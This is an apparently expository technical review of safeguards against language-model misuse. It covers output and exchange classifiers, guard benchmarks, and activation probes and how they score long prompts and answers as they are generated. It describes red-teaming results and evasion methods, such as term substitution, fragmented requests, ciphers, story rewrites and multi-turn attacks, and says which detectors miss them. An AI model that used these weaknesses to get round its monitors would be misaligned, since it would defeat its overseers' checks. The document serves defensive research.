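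An output classifier reads only the answer, so it can recognise dangerous instructions however the user obtained them. Services usually show answers as the model writes them, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues gave theirs an extra component that produces a raw score after each token, and trained it to predict whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score crosses a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

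Stopping is irreversible, since the system can't take back text that the user has seen or resume an answer it has cut off. The training reflects this by gradually replacing the probability at the current token with the highest probability so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max over τ ≤ t of σ(z_τ).

Here σ converts a raw score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training on the maximum score from the start would better match how the classifier is finally used, but only the highest-scoring token would contribute to learning, which can make training unstable. As with windowed perplexity, one high score anywhere is enough to cause a false alarm.

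An answer can look harmless when its danger depends on the prompt. "He usually leaves at eight and walks home through the park" could come from a short story, or it could answer someone who wants to follow a former partner. Attackers can create this ambiguity deliberately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could get past Anthropic's pair of input and output classifiers by asking the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, or by breaking a request into scattered fragments.

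An exchange classifier judges the answer together with its prompt. The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Because it sees the prompt, it can recognise a substitution that would look innocent in the answer alone. It can also catch a request scattered across the prompt once the model starts reassembling it, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data. An ordinary input classifier worked well for this without special training when it was also given the answer.

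### Red-teaming the exchange classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the two designs by paying outside testers to attack them. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

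| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals on live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative compute | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is about half that of the older pair, but it is based on only two discoveries. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. A tester may also send thousands of variations on one idea, so the queries aren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

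The systems differed in more than their inputs. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the older system used a smaller model to classify answers. The larger model accounts for the extra compute and may account for some of the improvement, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust. The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4 and the older pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much.

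Two other results support the exchange design. The only attack on it that answered all eight questions took a reported 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four attacks on the older pair. A later two-stage system built from exchange classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate, although half of the questions had changed by then. These results and the plain reason to expect an advantage make it likely that exchange classifiers are harder to evade, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

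### Specialised guards and general models

BELLS, a benchmark from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, tested whether guards on the market were better than general models with a simple prompt. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reported the results in July 2025, with most of the tests run that January and February. The benchmark contains 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. The general models received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

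The BELLS score combines detection rates on jailbreaks and on direct harmful requests with the false-positive rate on direct harmless prompts:

score = ¼ d(jailbreaks) + ¼ d(direct) + ½ (1 − f).

Six general models scored between 0.825 and 0.926, with GPT-4 the highest. Five specialised systems scored between 0.646 and 0.820. The best of these, NVIDIA's NeMo, used a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The lowest general score is close to the highest specialised score, and the uncertainty ranges of Mistral Large, NeMo and the commercial product Lakera Guard overlap.

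LLM Guard, an open-source product, evidently recognised the form of common jailbreaks but not the harm in the request, a problem it shared with some other specialised systems. It raised no false alarms, but it caught no direct requests in nine of the 11 harm categories and 3.3% in each of the other two. Its score of 0.700 implies that it still caught about 80% of the jailbreaks. Its developers had designed it to detect jailbreaks, so the result is better evidence of the risk of relying on it alone than of whether it did its intended job.

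Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because Meta built it to judge content. Mariaccia and colleagues tested it only on direct requests, where its detection rates averaged about 63% across the categories, compared with about 85% for GPT-4. But it did better than every general model on requests for expert advice, which suggests that some of the difference comes from conflicting definitions of harm. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it suggested the initial labels, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

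The score penalises false alarms only lightly. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 6.2%. In comments on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about the work, one reader argued that the harmless prompts were too innocuous to show how often prompted models raise false alarms. The reader also objected that using a model to monitor itself would roughly double the cost of a service. The benchmark's developers suggested using a smaller general model, which would add perhaps 10% to the cost, but had not tested this. Another commenter had also found in their own work that prompted general models performed better than specialised guards of similar size.

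By the following year, specialised guards had caught up with general models on direct requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%. The specialised guards were also typically about five times faster. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, although its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. The benchmark leaves out borderline prompts, which are the hardest to judge.

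An early run of *BELLS-O* showed a risk of using synthetic text. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small model caught 94%, while other systems' scores hardly changed. The small model had apparently picked up on the other Mistral model's style. A guard trained on synthetic data could learn the same shortcut, which is another reason to paraphrase the training examples.

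General models still did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests written in jailbreak form, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless ones. Few ordinary users write in jailbreak form, but people who write fiction or role-play sometimes do, so how much these false alarms matter depends on the service. Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose by only about one percentage point.

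The specialised group in the jailbreak test was five products built to detect jailbreaks or similar attacks. Waibl and colleagues did not run Qwen3Guard or other content guards on those prompts, and they could not test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which aren't available as separate products. The result is evidence against detectors that look for the form of an attack, but it doesn't show whether a guard trained to judge harmful content disguised in many ways would do worse than a general model.

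## How activation probes read the protected model

The protected model has to represent what a request is about in order to answer it. An activation probe uses that representation, so it avoids much of the interpretation that a guard classifier has to do. Developers fit the probe after training the protected model, without changing that model's weights.

### From hidden states to a decision

The simplest kind, a linear probe, works in four steps:

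1. The developer chooses one or more layers of the protected model.
2. At each token i, the probe computes a score zᵢ from the hidden state hᵢ at those layers.
3. It combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt.
4. It converts this score into a probability and flags the prompt if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The token score is

zᵢ = w · hᵢ + b,

where w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state and b is a constant. The dot product w · hᵢ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If hidden states are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space, and the score measures how far a point lies along it. A linear probe therefore works only if harmful and harmless text differ along some single direction. Nothing guarantees this, but language models do seem to represent many concepts in roughly this way.

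The usual method for finding w and b is logistic regression. Suppose a training prompt has the label y, which is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and the probe gives it a probability S of being harmful. The loss on that prompt is

−y log S − (1 − y) log(1 − S),

which is small when the probability is close to the label. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about making biological weapons. They also penalised large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit coincidences in the training data.

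A simpler method uses the difference of means. The developer averages the hidden states of the harmful examples to get μ₁ and those of the harmless examples to get μ₀, then sets

w = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = −½ w · (μ₁ + μ₀).

The constant puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. The difference of means needs no optimisation and is fairly stable with few examples, but it ignores how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, both on average 1 higher in harmful text. Within each class, the two vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The difference of means weights them equally, so noise from the second number hides most of the signal in the first, and the average scores of the two classes are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. With enough data, logistic regression would give the second number about a hundredth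 of the weight of the first, increasing the gap to 1.0 standard deviations.

### Which layers to read

Early layers mostly reflect individual words, and the last ones prepare the next-token prediction, so developers often probe a layer near the middle. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their probe's accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes stayed good up to the final layer, so the exact choice may not matter much after the early layers.

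A probe can also read every layer at once, by joining a token's hidden states into one long vector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared probes that read different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. This may be because some requests become recognisable only in later layers, for instance when the model first has to decode them.

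Developers can also choose what a probe reads within a layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the running hidden state. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on these outputs with probes on the running hidden state, using three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On chemical weapons, the feed-forward outputs did best, raising the log-scale AUROC by 6.6 to 12 percentage points over the running state. On biological weapons, the gains were only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and the best source varied between models.

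The size of the chemical result is surprising, because a probe that reads the running state at every layer can recover each layer's total contribution by subtraction. It can't split that total into its attention and feed-forward parts, which may explain some of the gap. Training may also find good weights more easily when the probe receives the contributions separately. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that the best source for one subject or model will be the best for another.

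### Why combining token scores is difficult

A prompt has one label but may have hundreds of thousands of token scores. The obvious way to combine them is to take the mean. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring the average, so training needs only one vector per prompt. But scoring the tokens separately shows which parts of the text produce a high score, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these token scores to draw heat maps over the text.

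Taking the mean of the token scores can hide a short harmful passage, as averaging perplexity over a whole prompt does. Suppose the probe flags any prompt that scores above zero. One prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score 4 each, and its other tokens score −2. A second prompt is harmless but contains one token that scores 5, perhaps the name of a poison in a history essay, and its other tokens also score −2.

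| Way of combining scores | Prompt with harmful passage | Harmless prompt with one odd token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.988 | −1.999 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| Highest exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest mean of ten consecutive tokens | 4 | −1.3 |

Under the mean, the harmful passage raises the score by only 0.012 compared with a prompt in which every token scores −2, and ordinary differences between prompts would hide a change that small. Taking the maximum preserves the passage's effect on the score, but the harmless prompt then scores higher than the harmful one, so no threshold can separate them correctly.

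When a probe's scores are combined by taking their maximum, false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer, as with windowed perplexity. A threshold chosen on short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones.

A single word can change a probe's classification. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". The probe used a weighted average rather than a maximum, so averaging doesn't fully prevent this sensitivity.

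An exponential moving average is a compromise. It updates a running score at each token,

eᵢ = αzᵢ + (1 − α)eᵢ₋₁,

and the probe uses the highest value the running score reaches. Recent tokens count most, so a harmful passage can raise the score however much harmless text comes before it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced this for long prompts, applying it to the tokens' probabilities rather than their raw scores. They trained the probe on means and changed only how they combined the scores afterwards. Their α of 0.5 gives half the weight to the current token, so it does little to suppress a single extreme score.

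A probe can also read only the last token, whose hidden state can draw on everything before it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that this did 2.1 to 2.6 points better than averaging over tokens on three models, although adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of a jailbreak lowered the F1 score by 4.8 points. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found that last-token probes consistently did poorly. Probes that took a plain or weighted average of all tokens worked best in their tests, probably because how serious a conversation is often depends on its whole context. When a harmful request is inside a code repository, though, nearly all of the context is irrelevant.

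### Attention weighting, MultiMax and rolling means

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two weight vectors, q for how much a token matters and v for how harmful it looks, and computes

Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ)(v · hᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ).

The exponentials let a few tokens dominate the average. A related design, the softmax probe, uses one vector to both score and weight the tokens, so the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight. A probe with two vectors can give little weight to an alarming word in an innocent setting, but it can also give too little weight to words that matter. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the probe gave most of its weight to harmless words about research, so it missed the high-stakes request that contained them.

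Attention weighting reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token in the earlier example gets a weight of e⁵ (about 148) and every other token gets a weight of 1, the harmful passage receives 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, and the score is 2.5. In a 10,000-token prompt, its share falls to 23% and the score to −0.6. Training on short prompts does not push the probe toward the more extreme weights that long prompts require.

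Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. A small neural network first transforms each hidden state into a shorter vector yᵢ. The probe then has several heads, each with its own weight vector vₖ, and adds up their highest scores:

Σₖ maxᵢ (vₖ · yᵢ).

Adding harmless text can't lower this score, because each head uses only its highest-scoring token. But the heads' highest scores may come from unrelated parts of the text. In a large code repository, one head might respond to a function that handles passwords and another to a network scanner in a different file, and the two pieces of code together could look like an attack.

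Their other design, the maximum of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, so the evidence has to be close together. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier tested a version with plain averages over 40 tokens. A short harmful passage can fill a window, but a single odd word produces a high average only if it outweighs its neighbours. Choosing the window length involves the same trade-off as in a perplexity filter.

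Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with harmful and harmless prompts that they had extended with code repositories. They trained the probes in this table only on shorter text:

| Way of combining scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention weighting | 87.88% | 0% |
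| Attention weighting in training, MultiMax in use | 0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. Methods that average over the whole prompt miss the harmful request, while those that pick out single tokens detect it but raise many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but in these results it missed too many harmful requests instead. Training an attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its misses to 1.34% and raised its false alarms to 1.17%, but required far more computation.

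These figures don't give a precise ranking. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds using short prompts, so a higher threshold for long ones would reduce MultiMax's false alarms but probably cause more misses. The MultiMax results also varied a lot between training runs. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The linear probes in the first two rows may have been badly trained, since the same training method produced a median AUROC of 0.81 on other datasets, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Still, the mean probably missed nearly everything because of dilution rather than poor training, since the same linear probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks.

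Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve an attention probe. Over about 2,500 attempts, the search rediscovered MultiMax and then found a more complicated variant that uses both the highest and lowest values. The final probe missed 4.76% of harmful long prompts and flagged 1.72% of harmless ones. However, the search used some long prompts to choose between programs, which gave its probes an advantage over the hand-designed ones.

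### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, which a probe can score all at once. A probe that checks an answer during generation has to score unfinished text, as an output classifier does, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange begins with 500 words of ordinary chemistry before turning to a weapon, its single label doesn't show where the harm starts.

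The probe in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) was trained on complete texts, and the system reruns it on the unfinished answer after each new token without adjusting for the difference. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also used a linear probe on all layers, but made two changes to its training to suit unfinished text.

The first is smoothing. During training, the probe replaces each token's raw score with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

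z̄ᵢ = (zᵢ + zᵢ₋₁ + … + zᵢ₋₁₅) / 16.

A single extreme token then has little effect, whereas a harmful passage should score highly for many tokens in a row. In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, because the system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. For a probe of the same type, He and colleagues used an α of 0.1, which smooths much more than the 0.5 used for prompts. An α of 0.1 would reduce the harmless prompt's highest score in the earlier example from 1.5 to −1.3.

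The second is a loss that gives more weight to tokens with high scores:

loss = Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(y, σ(z̄ᵢ)), with uᵢ = exp(z̄ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss from above, σ again converts a score into a probability, and the weights uᵢ add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set τ to 1.

To see why this helps, suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless opening, but only the first later becomes harmful. If all tokens have equal weight, the probe is trained to score the opening as harmful in the first exchange and harmless in the second, so the best compromise is a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. A system that can stop an answer at any moment would then have to tolerate middling scores on a lot of harmless text.

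Suppose a probe already works well on the exchange that becomes harmful, giving smoothed scores of −4 to 100 tokens in the opening and 3 to the 100 tokens that follow. With equal weights, the loss is about 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's scores up. With the softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.09% of the weight and the loss falls to 0.05, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless with little penalty.

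The same weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has 199 smoothed scores of −4 and one of 3, equal weights give a loss of only 0.03, because the error is one of 200 scores. Under the softmax weights, the high score gets 85% of the weight and the loss is about 2.6. This suits the system in use, where one high score is enough to stop an answer. Weighting scores by absolute value would work less well, because it would also penalise confident harmless scores early in a harmful exchange.

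On the jailbreak attempts described earlier, the probe let through the most attacks when it used neither smoothing nor softmax weighting. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Using both also worked better than training on the highest score so far, including the gradual version that Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier. Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

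The jailbreak attempts came from people who had attacked other systems, so the ablations show which training method works best on a fixed set of attacks but are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also truncated the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, far below the length at which Kramár and colleagues found the largest differences. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user might already have seen part of a harmful answer.

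He and colleagues argue that smoothing and softmax weighting still let a few technical terms dominate. Their version instead trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. On chemical weapons, it raised the log-scale AUROC from 78.9% to 81.0% with Llama 3.1, from 73.5% to 75.5% with Qwen 3 and from 76.4% to 77.6% with Gemma 2. The Llama gain was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. Penalizing uneven scores in harmless exchanges added another 0.5 to 0.7 points.

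The windows start one token apart, so a single extreme token lies inside 16 of them, and all eight of the highest-scoring windows may contain it. This weakens He and colleagues' explanation that the benefit comes from requiring several windows to support a decision. The benefit may instead come from spreading the training signal over more tokens. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

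Other kinds of probe can also run during generation. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attention probe can do this if the system keeps the numerator and denominator of the probe's formula as running totals and updates both with each token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that reads several layers and gives separate scores at each token for an unsafe answer and for made-up content.

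### Asking the protected model a question

A linear probe uses whatever the protected model represents, which may not include a clear judgement about harm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried prompting the model to form one. They appended a question about whether the conversation contained information that could enable biological harm, warned that the information might be disguised, and told the model not to be overzealous. The probe then read the hidden state of the final token.

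The question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place, so the system doesn't need to combine token scores. The probe also always reads the same position, after the same words. The method resembles using a general model as a guard, but a trained probe replaces the model's own classification, which gives the developer an adjustable score. The system has to process the question separately from the conversation so that it doesn't affect the answer the user receives.

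In their tests, this probe performed about as well as the one with an exponential moving average, and both did much better than one using the mean. Adding the question therefore had no clear advantage over combining scores with the moving average, and processing it takes extra computation and time. The question might help more with harm that a model recognises only when asked, but they didn't test this.

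### Retraining the last layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a design between a probe and a guard classifier. They copied the last layer of the protected model and trained the copy to complete the appended question with "harmful" or "not". The conversation passes through the shared earlier layers once. The original last layer then produces the answer for the user, and the copy produces the classification. Training the copy leaves the original unchanged, so it can't damage the model's other abilities.

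Unlike a linear probe, a retrained last layer has its own attention, so it can use the hidden states of the whole conversation and learn which parts matter for the classification. It detected harmful prompts better than any of the linear probes and nearly as well as a classifier made by retraining the entire model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement. If this holds for other models, nearly all the information needed for the classification is already present before the last layer.

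The retrained layers had a much higher loss on data like their training examples than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that building on a large model helps a classifier generalise to unfamiliar attacks in a way that can't be seen from the training data. A developer who chose between designs by their loss on familiar data could therefore pick the wrong one.

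Some of the test prompts came from attackers who had targeted Claude 3.5 models, whereas the probes and retrained layers used Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody had tried to get past these detectors directly. The lack of such a test could be especially important for detectors that share the protected model's computations, because an attack that works against the model may also work against the detector.

### Access and fitting

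A probe needs the protected model's hidden states at every token it scores. Companies that serve their own models can obtain these by modifying the serving software, but a customer who receives only text through an interface can't build a probe for that model. A text classifier needs only the text, so a developer can use the same one with any model.

The probe's weights are also specific to one model. A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers and one in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a weight vector for one has the wrong length for the other. Two models with hidden states of equal length still arrange information differently, because nothing in training makes the same position represent the same thing in both. A developer who switches models can reuse the labelled text, but has to run it through the new model, fit the probe again and choose a new threshold. An update to the same model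 can also require refitting the probe.

A probe can be trained on little data. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 prompts and stored the hidden states from the one layer their probes read, so they could try many designs without running Gemini again. Storing the hidden states from every layer takes far more space. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training and fit several probes to them at once.

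A probe is also limited by what the protected model can decode. He et al. tested a probe on harmful text in five ciphers that Llama 3.1 couldn't read, and the probe's AUROC was only about 0.6. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining, almost as high as on plain text. A model that can't decode a request can't give a useful answer to it, so these failures matter less than those of a separate guard classifier, which may be unable to read text that the protected model can.

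## Accuracy of probes and guards on the same data

In tests on the same inputs, the better probes detect harm about as well as small or medium-sized guards, while the strongest large guards usually do somewhat better overall. The order can reverse for some kinds of input, and it also depends on whether the guard's developer trained it for the task.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies with different designs:

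| Study | What the detector looks for | Training data for the probe | Guards | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Prompts about biological weapons | About 70,000 synthetic prompts | Fine-tuned on the same prompts | Log-scale AUROC for false-positive rates of 0.1% to 10% |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A quarter of a synthetic set of exchanges | Fine-tuned on the same set | Attacks missed at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat |
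| Kramár and colleagues | Prompts seeking help with cyberattacks | 3,175 prompts | Prompted, with no training | Weighted average of error rates |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Conversations that could have serious consequences | About 8,000 synthetic texts | Some fine-tuned on the same texts, others prompted | AUROC, and detection rate at 1% false positives |

Because the studies use different measures, comparing their figures makes no sense. Only the ranking of the detectors within each study is informative.

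### Guards trained on the same data as the probe

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and guards on the same examples, which removes one source of unfairness from the comparison. Their four guards were models of different sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, which they estimate use about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the protected model. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were disguised questions about dangerous biology, and some of the disguises did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to jailbreak guarded models. The test includes these prompts only if an output classifier flagged the model's answer as harmful, so it leaves out attacks that also evaded that classifier. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that often sound dangerous, which makes false alarms more frequent than in ordinary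 traffic.

The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest guard. The probes that used an exponential moving average or an appended question ranked between the guards with 2% and 9% compute overhead. The retrained last layer performed about as well as the guard with 25% overhead.

Testing only the mean probe would have suggested that probes are worse than even a very small guard, but the moving-average probe performed better with the same weights. The ranking may be slightly too favourable to the probes, because longer training of the small underlying models might have improved the small guards.

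Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later compared a more elaborate probe with two stronger guards, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fine-tuned model about a third of its size. The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with the smoothing and softmax weighting described earlier. It needed only about a quarter of the training exchanges, and training it on more did not improve it. Its training labels were probabilities from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, but labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well.

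They tested all three on the roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts from their comparison of probe designs, with each threshold again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. None of the attackers had contributed to the training data. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller guard and almost as few as Haiku 4.5 did. The comparison is close to what a developer needs, because it holds false alarms at a realistic level and uses attacks written by people. However, this probe design had performed best on these same attempts, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

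The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guards did. Matching the detectors on WildChat can hide this difference because scientific requests make up little of the traffic. Suppose they are 1% of conversations, and a probe flags 2% of them while a guard flags 0.5%. The difference adds 0.015 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but a biologist using the service would get four times as many false alarms from the probe. Raising the probe's threshold to protect these users would let more attacks through, so the near-tie with Haiku 4.5 might not hold in a test that also matched the detectors on scientific requests.

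McKenzie and colleagues found that the size of a fine-tuned guard does not reliably predict its accuracy. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B had a higher average AUROC than fine-tuned guards with 1 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 12 billion, but a lower one than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The larger Gemma guard performed poorly on text unlike its training data, possibly because its training settings were poorly chosen. Describing a probe as "equivalent to a 12-billion-parameter guard" is therefore risky, since a differently trained guard of the same size might be more accurate.

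### Gemini as a guard against cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. They trained the probes on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They trained each probe design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. They did not train the Gemini guards for the task, but they tried eight other instructions, none of which reduced both misses and false alarms.

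To choose thresholds and rank the detectors, they combined the error rates on different kinds of prompt:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests about cybersecurity. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Narrative rewrites missed |
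|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Probe trained with rolling means, used with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.5% | 1.73% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Final AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.1% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
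| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |

In the results of Kramár and colleagues, the probe in the third row has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro, which contradicts their statement that it outperforms all the language models. Their more cautious claim, that the best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite, is consistent with the results.

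The weighted errors are hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine error rates published for Flash gives about 3.1% instead of 2.04%, so the calculation must have involved another step. Flash still ranks first when we apply the same weights to every detector, so this discrepancy probably doesn't explain why the written claim and the results disagree.

On long prompts, the selected probe missed half as many attacks as Flash. It also flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, versus 0.7% for Flash, so part of its advantage may come from a lower threshold. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so reading the text with a language model isn't enough by itself to reliably find a short request among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

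The selected probe had a larger advantage over Flash on existing jailbreaks, which Kramár and colleagues made by applying published methods, such as appending an optimised suffix, to harmful requests. The probe missed 2.41% of these, while Flash missed 8.74%. The mean linear probe missed 70.48%, so only some probe designs have this advantage.

Flash did much better than the selected probe on the narrative rewrites. Of 431 requests woven into stories, Flash missed 89 and the selected probe missed 183. The probe in the third row, which has the same design during training but combines token scores differently, missed only 99. At least part of the selected probe's weakness therefore seems to come from averaging over ten-token windows, rather than from too little information in the hidden states about the intent behind a story. The averaging might dilute brief signs of harm in a fluent narrative.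 Kramár and colleagues still preferred the selected probe because the results with MultiMax varied much more between training runs.

The selected probe was also weak on attacks that developed over several turns. It missed 26.25% of them, about twice Flash's 13.51%. It was trained on only 41 such attacks, so more examples might narrow the gap.

Probes raised fewer false alarms on security questions. The selected probe flagged 10 of 149 short harmless requests about cybersecurity (6.71%), and Flash flagged 21 (14.09%). With so few requests, the exact ratio is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues had over 33,000 ordinary short prompts, and the selected probe flagged more than twice as many of these as Flash did. At their rates of 0.7% and 0.3%, a million such prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms from the probe and 3,000 from Flash. The AlphaEvolve probe would raise about 1,000, but it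 missed 32.05% of the multi-turn attacks.

The overall ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The selected probe then had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash, and another version of the rolling-means probe did slightly better. They changed the weights because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks. At its stricter threshold, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the narrative rewrites.

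This comparison favours the probes because Kramár and colleagues could choose new thresholds for them to suit the new weights, while the Gemini guards' yes-or-no classifications stayed the same.

A weighted average can also hide a very high error rate on one kind of input. With the earlier weights, the plain attention probe had the same average as Pro, 0.94%, but it missed 92.21% of long attacks. That makes it unsuitable for developers whose users can submit long documents.

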